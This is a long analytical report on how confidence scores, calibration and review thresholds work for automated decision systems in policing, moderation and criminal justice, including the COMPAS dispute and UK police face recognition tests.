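A threshold set in English met its 95% accuracy target in only 8 of the other 51 languages and regional variants, although Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) never rose above 0.030 in any of them. The likely reason is that Jev was already right more than 95% of the time in English, so the threshold let almost everything through. In harder languages, accuracy and confidence both fell, so the scores stayed well calibrated but the English threshold was too low to meet the target. An agency could detect the drop in accuracy if it monitored the average confidence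 score.

Content moderation is nearer to police work, because the texts are hostile and the rules need interpretation. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how often Jev was right overall and how often it was right when its confidence was at least 0.8:

| Task | Right overall | Share scored 0.8 or more | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
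| Reddit community rules, full test | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Offensive posts (HateXplain) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Facebook hate-speech policy | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Reddit rules, six large communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Safe or unsafe Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |

In every row, the high-scoring decisions are right more often than the rest, so the scores are useful for ranking decisions. But they don't reliably match real error rates. With the same threshold, about one automatic decision in 18 would be wrong on the Bluesky posts and almost one in three on the full Reddit test.

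The gap is wider than it looks, because Jev's confidence score is usually lower than the probability it assigns to its answer. Brom and Weigang give the formula for confidence as (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where p is the probability of the chosen answer and k is the number of options. With two options, a confidence of 0.8 means a probability of 0.9. On the HateXplain posts, then, Jev gave its answers a probability of at least 90% but was right 75% of the time. Some of its errors may be cases on which reasonable people disagree, since answers were judged against the human labellers' choices. Laya did much worse. On the Facebook policy task, only 28% of its decisions with a confidence of 0.8 or more were right.

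### Why laboratory calibration fails in use

A calibration test measures one model on one set of cases, and the base rate is the thing most likely to differ in the field. Suppose half the clips in a laboratory test show a gun, and nine in ten of the clips that score 0.9 show one. Since the prior odds in the test were 1 to 1, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If a station uses the same software and one clip in 100 there shows a gun, the odds for a clip that scores 0.9 are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so only about 8% of those clips show a gun.

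An agency that knows both base rates can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. The correction works only if guns, and the things that resemble them, look the same in the station as they did in the test. Benchmarks often have unrealistic base rates by design. The Reddit test above pairs every comment that breaks a rule with one that doesn't, so half its cases are violations.

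New cameras and poor images can also make a calibration less accurate. Geradts found hardly any difference between ethnic groups on passport photographs, but large differences on simulated security-camera stills and video. A laboratory that tested only passport photographs would have concluded that one calibration was fair to everyone. Including image quality in the calibration made one recogniser's likelihood ratios on video much more reliable but did not change the gap between groups.

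A calibration fitted to one kind of image can sometimes work on another. Geradts fitted a conversion from scores to likelihood ratios on synthetic security-camera stills, then applied it to real surveillance photographs of 130 people, after adjusting each score using comparisons with 600 other faces. It performed almost as well as a conversion fitted to the real photographs, and both gave misleading evidence in about 0.5% of pairs. But when he used only the 100 most similar of the 600 faces, 4–7% of the pairs of different people produced evidence of a match. Geradts chose the successful version after comparing several, so it needs to be tested on other cameras.

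Rare events cause a different problem because there are too few real cases to check the scores against. Suppose a weapon detector produces ten alerts a year with scores around 0.95, and all ten are correct. The chance of this is 60% if 95% of such alerts are correct in the long run, and still 11% if only 80% are. A year of perfect results therefore can't reliably distinguish a calibrated detector from one with four times as many false alerts as its scores imply.

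### Calibration by group and the COMPAS dispute

The fivefold gap between ethnic groups in Geradts's likelihood ratios came from synthetic faces. On real photographs, a single calibration overstated the evidence for Indian faces relative to White ones by a factor of about eight in one set and less than two in another. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, define group calibration for face pairs to mean that pairs with the same similarity score are equally likely to show the same person, whatever group the people belong to.

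Calibration is different from equal precision, which means that the share of accepted matches that are correct is the same in every group. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities. If one group's accepted matches all score 0.81 and another's all score 0.99, precision is 81% for the first group and 99% for the second. A given score indicates the same probability of a correct match in both groups, but accepted matches are much less reliable in the first.

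The best-known argument about whether scores match real error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

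Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica was looking at the wrong rates. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge who saw such a score could therefore draw much the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together:

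false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag.

We can derive the formula by counting people, for example in two groups of 1,000 that both have a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35.

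| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of those, flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| All flagged, at a precision of 0.6 | 542 | 433 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A person who will not reoffend is 50% more likely to be flagged in group A than in group B, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure. With these base rates and the precision and miss rates above, the formula gives false positive rates close to those ProPublica found.

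In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about the scores themselves. If a tool is calibrated within each of two groups, its average score for reoffenders, for non-reoffenders, or both must differ between the groups, unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The result holds for any prediction method, so better software can reduce the conflict but not remove it.

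An agency therefore has to choose between calibration and equal false positive rates. The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, since otherwise a judge or officer would have to know a person's group to interpret it. Equal false positive rates can be defended on the grounds that people who would not reoffend shouldn't face a higher chance of detention because others in their group would. Unequal rates are a serious problem if flagged people go to jail, and less serious if they get a text message reminding them of a court date.

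The base rates are also open to dispute. ProPublica counted new charges, which depend on who commits crimes, where police patrol and whom they stop. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's offending relative to the other's. Testing the score against arrest records can't detect this, because the distortion comes from the records.

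### Studies of the tools police use

In criminal justice, outside researchers can check calibration most easily for risk assessment, since courts record who was arrested again or failed to appear. Risk assessment is also a large part of the field. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes AI in criminal justice as mostly conventional statistics such as regression.

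There is very little evidence on whether the newer tools' confidence scores match their real error rates. Geradts's study includes one commercial face recognition system in forensic use, identified only as System C. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face recognition give error rates at particular thresholds, but these don't show how likely a match with a given score is to be correct in actual police use.

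No published study appears to compare the confidence scores of weapon detectors, gunshot sensors, number-plate readers or report-writing software with confirmed outcomes in police use. The tests of language and decision models used exam questions, financial documents, voice commands and social media posts, so they show how calibration fails but not how badly it would fail in a control room.

A force could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply if its vendor supplies the scores. It would need to store the score with every output, draw a random sample from each band of scores, including the bands that nobody normally reviews, and find out which outputs were right. In the earlier example, the band had an average score of 0.95, but 82% of its alerts were right. A sample of 200 alerts from that band would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is small enough to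 detect the 13-point difference.

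## How a review threshold is calculated

An agency can use calibrated scores to estimate how likely an error is in each case. To set a review threshold, it also needs to know how much harm an error would do, what resources a review takes and how often the reviewer is right. The standard rule for combining these factors goes back to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described when a pattern-recognition system should leave an input unclassified.

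### The cost rule

For a single case, let:

- p be the probability that the system is right
- r be the probability that the reviewer would be right
- E be the cost of a wrong decision
- R be the cost of a review

If the system decides, the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If a person decides, it is R for the review plus (1 − r)E for the chance that the reviewer is wrong. The system should therefore decide when

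(1 − p)E < R + (1 − r)E

which simplifies to

p > r − R/E

Suppose an error costs 10,000 and a review costs 50, so R/E is 0.005. If the reviewer is always right, the threshold is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.945.

Chow's rule assumes an infallible reviewer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves the version for fallible reviewers who cost nothing: the system decides whenever it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) accounts for the cost of review by treating a consultation as worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

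In the formula, r is the reviewer's accuracy on cases near the threshold, which are harder than average. If reviewers were right on only 80% of those, the threshold would fall to 0.795, and the system would decide some cases with about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Sending those cases to reviewers would be even worse, so an agency in this position should probably look for better evidence or better reviewers, or stop using the system for that decision.

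The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors near the threshold can be costly. Brom and Weigang applied the cost rule to Laya, one of the decision models in their audit, on requests in Portuguese. They measured costs in human reviews, so reviewing every request would cost 1 per request. When an error cost as much as 10 reviews, the rule cost 0.99 per request with Laya's original scores and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, those figures rose to 3.04 and 1.28, so reviewing every request would have cost less even with the corrected scores.

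### When a false accusation and a miss cost different amounts

Suppose software matches number plates to a list of stolen cars and can order a stop, dismiss the match or ask a person. Let q be the probability that the car is stolen, F the cost of stopping an innocent driver and M the cost of missing a stolen car. With an infallible reviewer, there are two thresholds:

- order a stop without review if q > 1 − R/F
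- dismiss the match without review if q < R/M

Suppose a mistaken stop costs 10,000 (F), a missed match costs 2,000 (M) and a human review costs 50 (R). The system then orders a stop if the probability that the match is correct is above 0.995, dismisses the match if it is below 0.025, and sends anything in between to a person for review. If the software were looking for guns and a miss cost 100,000, it could dismiss only cases with a probability below 0.0005.

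Reviewer errors change these thresholds, especially the lower one. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm matches for 5% of innocent drivers and wrongly clear 5% of stolen cars. Each review of an innocent driver then has an expected false-accusation cost of 500, ten times the cost of the review itself. The upper threshold falls slightly, to 0.984, but the lower one rises from 0.025 to 0.23. If most drivers in a group are innocent, sending them all to a fallible reviewer can do more harm than dismissing the matches.

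Separate thresholds can help even when the two errors are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is not the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results with a threshold for each category. But each threshold needs its own checked cases. Brom and Weigang tried this with 59 categories and about 17 checked cases in each. With a target of 99% accuracy, thresholds based on the sample accuracy missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials. When they added a safety margin to allow for chance, the system couldn't decide any cases.

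### Pricing a wrongful arrest

One objection is that nobody can put a price on a wrongful arrest. The person may lose a job or spend a night in a cell, and a formula that weighs these harms against ten minutes of staff time seems to leave out what makes the arrest wrong.

Every review threshold implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with a review, whether or not anyone states it. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, a threshold of t implies that one error is as bad as 1/(1 − t) reviews. That is 20 reviews at a threshold of 0.95 and 200 at 0.995. If a review takes ten minutes, an agency that lets arrests go ahead without review at 0.95 is acting as if a wrongful arrest were no worse than 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time. Stating the judgment at least lets other people object to it.

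Another reply is to treat the harm from an error as unlimited. R/E then shrinks to zero and the threshold becomes r, the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer is infallible, a person reviews every case; otherwise, the decision goes to whichever of the reviewer and the software is more likely to be right, regardless of staff time. Someone who thinks a human should decide on an arrest even when the software is more accurate has a different objection, about accountability or the right to be heard, which no value of E can represent.

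The objection is strongest when it points out that the formula adds the money the agency saves by skipping a review to the harm an error does to the person arrested, as if both fell on the same party. An agency that sets E by the harm errors do to the agency itself will set the threshold too low. Brom and Weigang write that which error is worse "is not a statistical question" and that whoever is accountable for the process has to help settle it.

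### The trade-off between coverage and error

An agency can also choose a threshold by working backwards from the results it could get. Using a sample of checked cases, it plots the coverage and selective error at each possible threshold. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), finding the best threshold for a new review cost is trivial once this curve exists.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives an example from medicine, in which software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways:

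| Threshold | Coverage | Right among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The software is wrong about two thirds of all cases, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.6%, which would apply to about 90 of the 10,000 stays.

The curve also shows how many reviews it takes to avoid each further error. In Brom and Weigang's test, the decision model Jev made 53 errors on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Sending the least confident 10% to a person removed 32 of them, or about one error for every three reviews. The next 10% took about six reviews per error avoided, and beyond that almost no errors were left. An agency that considers avoiding an error worth four or five reviews would stop at a coverage of about 90%.

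### Fixed error targets and how many cases they need

Many agencies would rather set a limit such as "no more than 1% of automatic decisions may be wrong". Unlike the cost rule, this limits the average error rate. Suppose 900 cases each have a 0.1% chance of error and another 100 each have a 10% chance. The overall rate is about 1.1%, so a limit of 2% would let the system decide all 1,000. The cost rule with a threshold of 0.995 would send the 100 riskier cases to a person.

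The simplest method is to choose the lowest threshold at which the sample meets the target. Brom and Weigang tested this method in 190 settings and it failed in 147, meaning that more than 5% of the thresholds chosen this way missed the target on the wider set of cases. In typical settings, about half of them missed it. If the sample only just meets the target, the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it.

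A safer method uses an upper bound on the error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least, say, 5% of the time. With no errors in n cases, it is the e that satisfies

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Even a single error in the sample raises the number of cases needed by more than half:

| Error rate to rule out | Checked cases with no errors | Checked cases with one error |
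|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 90 |
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |

All these cases must score above the threshold, so a system with 20% coverage has to process about 15,000 cases to supply 3,000. Someone also has to find out the correct answer for each of the 3,000. The Metropolitan Police's face recognition produced 2,077 alerts in all of 2024–25. Even if every alert had been correct, that would have shown only that the error rate was below about 0.14%.

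Trying many thresholds on the same sample is also risky, because one may pass by luck. A method called Learn then Test addresses this by starting at the highest threshold with enough cases to test and moving down until one fails. It met its guarantee in all 190 of Brom and Weigang's settings, but it can lower coverage a lot. For Jev in Portuguese with a target of 99%, thresholds based on sample accuracy automated 85% of requests and missed the target in 39% of trials, while Learn then Test automated 34% and missed it in 1.4%. With only 250 checked requests, no threshold passed its test at that target.

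### Conformal methods and the legal triage study

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single answer. An analyst takes a sample of checked cases and notes the probability the system assigned to the right answer in each. If that probability was at least 0.30 in 90% of the cases, then for each new case the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. The exact method adds a small correction for sample size. As long as the new cases resemble the checked ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer.

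The length of the list can then serve as a review threshold. If a sound gets 0.84 for gunshot, 0.11 for firework and 0.04 for a backfiring car, only "gunshot" is on the list and the system decides. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the list has two answers and a person reviews the sound.

The 90% applies to all the lists together, but the system acts only on lists with one answer, and those can be right less often. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) used the facts of 1,000 cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Standard conformal prediction with a 95% target decided 29% of the cases but got only 85.9% of those right. Always answering "violation" would have been more accurate, because the Court found a violation in 89.8% of all the cases.

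Saka then set a separate threshold for each answer, using Clopper–Pearson bounds. With these thresholds, the system decided 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of them right. The study reports that errors that escaped review made up 0.5% of all cases. Among the cases the system decided, about 3% were wrong.

The average also hides failures on the less common answer. The thresholds were meant to keep errors below 5% for each answer. In 200 random splits of the data, they missed that target 1.5% of the time for "violation" and 46% of the time for "no violation", because there were too few "no violation" cases to test on. A policing system could likewise meet its target on average because it is right about the many ordinary cases, even if its error rate on the few most important cases is unknown.

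### Certified thresholds under new conditions

Learn then Test and conformal methods both assume that new cases come from the same mix as the checked ones. In Brom and Weigang's audit, a small change was enough to break the guarantee. They gave Laya, which they had trained on similar requests, about 3,000 further Portuguese requests from the same collection, and its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. Thresholds that Learn then Test had certified for 99% accuracy then missed that target in 30% of trials, although the guarantee allows only 5%.

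A threshold's safety margin determines how far accuracy can fall before the threshold misses its target. The answers that Jev's English threshold accepted were 96.2% right against a target of 95%, a margin of 1.2 points. In the 51 other languages and regional variants, the threshold met the target wherever accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and missed it wherever accuracy fell by 1.2 or more. Certified thresholds failed in the same 43 languages and variants as uncertified ones.

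The audit also followed streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through, and checked accuracy in each block of 500 requests after the change. The target was again 95%:

| Response to the change | Blocks below target when new topics appeared | Blocks below target when some categories swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and threshold | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
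| Keep the model, certify a new threshold for every block | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold worked much better than retraining, though it still left many blocks below the target. It also took a lot of human work, since people had to check 302 of every 1,000 requests when new topics appeared and 572 when categories swapped meaning.

A threshold can become unreliable when an agency changes how it uses the scores, just as it can when the cases change. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of its model's single answers with a confidence of 80–90% were right. When the model scored 32 answers to each question and only the highest-scoring one was kept, 78% of the kept answers in that range were right. Picking the highest score favours answers that the model overrates. The same could happen when police software searches many images and passes on only the best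 match, so an agency should test its threshold on the whole process rather than on single comparisons.

Sometimes no threshold is good enough. Brom and Weigang asked Jev to rate the truthfulness of political claims on a six-point scale, using only their wording. Only 45% of its 20 most confident answers were right. A conformal list with a 90% target contained the right rating about 90% of the time, but only by including around four of the six ratings.

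### When raising the threshold does not reduce error

Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate, but not always. According to Doku's confidence gate theorem, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the scores above it taken together. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone.

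Suppose a system scores 100 cases between 0.8 and 0.9 and gets 96 right, and scores another 100 above 0.9 and gets 90 right. With a threshold of 0.8, it is right 93% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the more accurate group, and accuracy falls to 90%.

Inversion zones are likely when the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Doku used film ratings on a five-point scale and treated a prediction as more certain when the system had more past ratings for the person and the film. This worked well for people new to the system, where dropping the least certain 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012. But when the system learned from older ratings and predicted later ones, dropping the least certain 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, and dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. The system had plenty of data about some people whose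 tastes had since changed. A police risk score could fail in the same way if it treats a long but outdated record as a reason for certainty.

A better score can partly fix the problem. Doku trained five versions of the model and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Dropping the least certain 25% of predictions cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, though the error rose slightly at one point along the way. An agency can look for inversion zones by sorting checked cases into bands by score and comparing each band's accuracy with the accuracy of all the cases above it.

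Even without an inversion zone, raising the threshold can increase the total number of errors. If the system is correct in 93% of the cases in a band and reviewers are correct in 85%, moving 1,000 of those cases to reviewers adds about 80 errors. The selective error still falls because the system no longer decides those cases.

### Reviewer capacity

Agencies often set the threshold according to how many reviewers they have. Four people who each spend six hours a day on reviews, at ten minutes a case, can handle 144 cases. If the system receives 1,000 cases a day, the agency can set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 14% go to review. This keeps the queue manageable but doesn't limit the error rate. On a day with twice as many cases, the same staff can review only the lowest-scoring 7%.

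Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best threshold when cases have to wait for a reviewer. It has the same form as Chow's rule:

threshold = 1 − D/E

Here D is the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes for other cases. In the earlier example, a review cost 50 and the threshold was 0.995. If a long queue adds 450 in delay costs, D rises to 500 and the threshold falls to 0.95. Adjusting the threshold to the queue minimises the total cost, but two people with the same score can then be treated differently depending on how busy the reviewers are.

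The model assumes that reviewers are always right. It also takes into account that an agency sees errors only in the cases a person checks. If the first few decisions in a band happen to be right, the agency may accept the whole band without review and never discover its mistake. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues starts by treating every band as unreliable, so people check cases until there is good evidence that a band is safe. To catch later changes, Brom and Weigang also checked a random 5% of the accepted cases in their tests of changing requests, because the cases below the threshold are harder and therefore a poor guide to the ones above it.

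A system can reason further about a doubtful case before deciding whether to send it to a person. Zhuang and colleagues' largest model answers at once when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise reasons step by step first. On 7,800 questions about applying written rules, it answered 39% at once and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94 new ones. An extra step like this could leave reviewers with far fewer cases, though the model may be highly confident in its new errors.

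### Models that learn when to defer

A confidence threshold ignores what reviewers are good at. Suppose a system is 70% likely to be right about each of two images. The first is a night-time picture, which reviewers judge correctly 60% of the time, and the second is a partly hidden face, which they judge correctly 90% of the time. Any confidence threshold sends both images to a person or neither, although only the second should go.

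Learning to defer trains a model to predict where the human will do better, an approach that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues. The training requires records of what reviewers decided in many cases and what turned out to be true. Few police forces are likely to have such records, and the model may need retraining when the reviewers change.

Even a perfect deferral model can waste information, because it chooses between the system's answer and the person's instead of combining the information each has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on two clues, one available only to the system and the other only to the expert. Neither the system nor the expert can do better than guess alone, so any rule for choosing between them is right half the time. A model given both clues is always right. An officer who knows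 that a suspect is in prison, for example, could correct a confident face match, but only if the process lets the officer add that fact.

### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

If a system declines to decide uncertain cases, its average accuracy normally rises, but some groups may gain much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. In one, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When it decided every case, it was right 65% of the time for the worst group and 77% for the next worst. When it decided only the half it was most confident about, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

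In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the group the model classified worst fell as the threshold rose. Hair colour was correlated with gender in those photographs. A model that uses gender as a shortcut will be confident and wrong about people who don't fit the pattern, and a threshold removes only low-confidence errors.

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose each group has 100 people:

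| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 80 | 40 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 10 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy if the system decides every case | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy if it decides only confident cases | 94% | 67% |

The threshold raises the combined accuracy from 80% to 83%, but people in group B are worse off among the automatic decisions. Their cases also go to review more often, 40% of the time compared with 15%.

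More frequent review may be a disadvantage in itself. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, looked at predictions of reoffending and at consumer credit. They argue that a neutral-looking threshold can send members of some groups to a different process, with longer waits and more dependence on who reviews the case. They criticise a version of review in which the reviewer doesn't see the system's uncertain predictions. They prefer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, though they consider it unproven that this improves decisions.

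Jones and colleagues had more success with changing the model. They trained it to be about equally accurate for every group before any threshold applied, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for all of them. This training requires group labels for each example, which agencies don't always have. Testing each group separately requires the same labels and many more cases. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 error-free cases for the population as a whole, but about 1,500 when testing five groups separately.

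## Thresholds in police face recognition

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They run these searches after an event to identify people in images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. The search software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, has an alert threshold. In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported how often the software returns the right person and how often it returns the wrong one at five threshold settings.

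### The test of the national database

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. The database held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and didn't in 3,914.

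With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two. It couldn't process the remaining photograph. But without a threshold, the other 3,914 searches could return only wrong candidates.

The second and third columns of this table are the laboratory's results. The last two columns, calculated from them, show the share of returned lists that contain the right person, depending on how many of the people searched for are in the database.

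| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Lists with the right person if 30% are in the database | The same if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | over 99% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 94% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 76% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 57% | 14% |

Suppose police make 10,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, and 3,000 are for people in the database. The software returns a list containing the right person in 2,970 of those searches. It also returns a list in 189 of the other 7,000 searches, so 2,970 of the 3,159 lists, or 94%, contain the right person. If only 500 of the 10,000 searches are for people in the database, 495 lists contain the right person and about 257 contain only wrong people, so the share falls to 66%.

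The 30% and 5% figures are invented, and police can't easily find out the real share because they would need to know who was in each picture. The example also assumes photographs as clear as the laboratory's, a database of the same size, and an even mix of ethnic groups and sexes. A list that contains the right person may also contain the wrong people.

Each time the threshold is lowered by another step, it adds more false matches than the step before. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5% of the people who are in the database and adds false matches in 0.2% of searches for people who are not. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds another 0.3% of the people in the database and adds false matches in 19.5% of searches for people who are not.

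The 3,914 searches produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.90, but the true rate may not be zero. If the searches were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.08%. It could be higher than that, because the searches used roughly ten photographs of each volunteer, and a face that produces one false match tends to produce others.

### Error rates for different groups

The averages hide large differences between groups:

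| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. Even 5% is far above the 0.1% for White women. If 5% of the people searched for are in the database, about 98% of the lists returned at 0.80 for White women contain the right person, compared with about 35% for Black women. An officer should therefore trust the same score much less when the search is for a Black woman.

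Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in the test, but the software then failed to return 17% of the Black men and 1% of the Asian men who were in the database.

In a search like this, a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated who would top the candidate lists if the people searched for were not in the database and had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the top candidates. These shares depend partly on the test database, which held equal numbers from each group.

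A threshold of 0.70 reduced false matches for every group, but unevenly. With an even mix of searches and no threshold, a Black woman appeared at the top of the list in about 20 of every 100 searches for people who weren't in the database, and a White man in about 13. With the threshold, those numbers fell to about 13 for Black women and 1 for White men.

The Home Office replies that a trained user and an investigating officer both check every match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. It says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It doesn't give the working threshold, which police have both raised and lowered, but it says over 99% of people are found at that setting. In the laboratory's table, that share (the TPIR) reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences in false matches are large.

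The software is also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the current version is 5.9 and quotes Cognitec as saying its upgrades have greatly reduced bias.

### Database size and image quality

The national database is about 106 times as large as the one in the test, and each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If false matches were spread evenly across searches, the rate in a database c times as large would be

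larger FPIR = 1 − (1 − FPIR)^c

At a threshold of 0.85, this raises the chance of a false match from 0.2% to about 19%. At 0.80, it raises the chance from 2.7% to about 94%, so nearly every search for someone who isn't in the database would return another person.

These estimates are probably too high, because false matches cluster. If a few unusual faces cause most of them, a larger database mainly adds more false matches for the same faces. The national database also has a different mix of people. Still, a threshold that looks safe with 180,000 photographs may not be safe with 19 million. The TPIR hardly changes with database size, because the score between two photographs of the same person doesn't depend on who else is in the database.

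Image quality affects both error rates. The laboratory's photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographer usually retook any that were blurred. In its report on Cognitec, the laboratory warns that poorer images can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

Even small defects can lower the score of a correct match. In an earlier test with the same group of volunteers, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) examined NEC's NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches the right person scored lower, typically because of reflections in glasses, or frames or shadows across the eyes. The software still ranked the right person first every time,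 but any threshold high enough to exclude all the wrong people would have rejected those 13 correct matches.

The identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is typical of two photographs of one person, so no practical threshold would separate them.

Poor images can also increase false matches. Before the software compares a face, it checks whether the face is large, clear and frontal enough to use. When Mansfield relaxed these checks on street video, the TPIR at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, but the FPIR rose from 0.25% to 0.30% because some of the additional faces were poorer in quality. A force that publishes only its face-match threshold therefore omits settings that affect its error rates.

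None of these tests covers ageing. The laboratory took each volunteer's photographs within a day or two, while a custody photograph may be years old. Mansfield expects recognition to be worse with older photographs.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. Using the same photographs, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) found that two images of the same person never scored below 3,981 and images of different people never scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores found every searched person who was in the database and returned no false matches, so accuracy did not differ between demographic groups.

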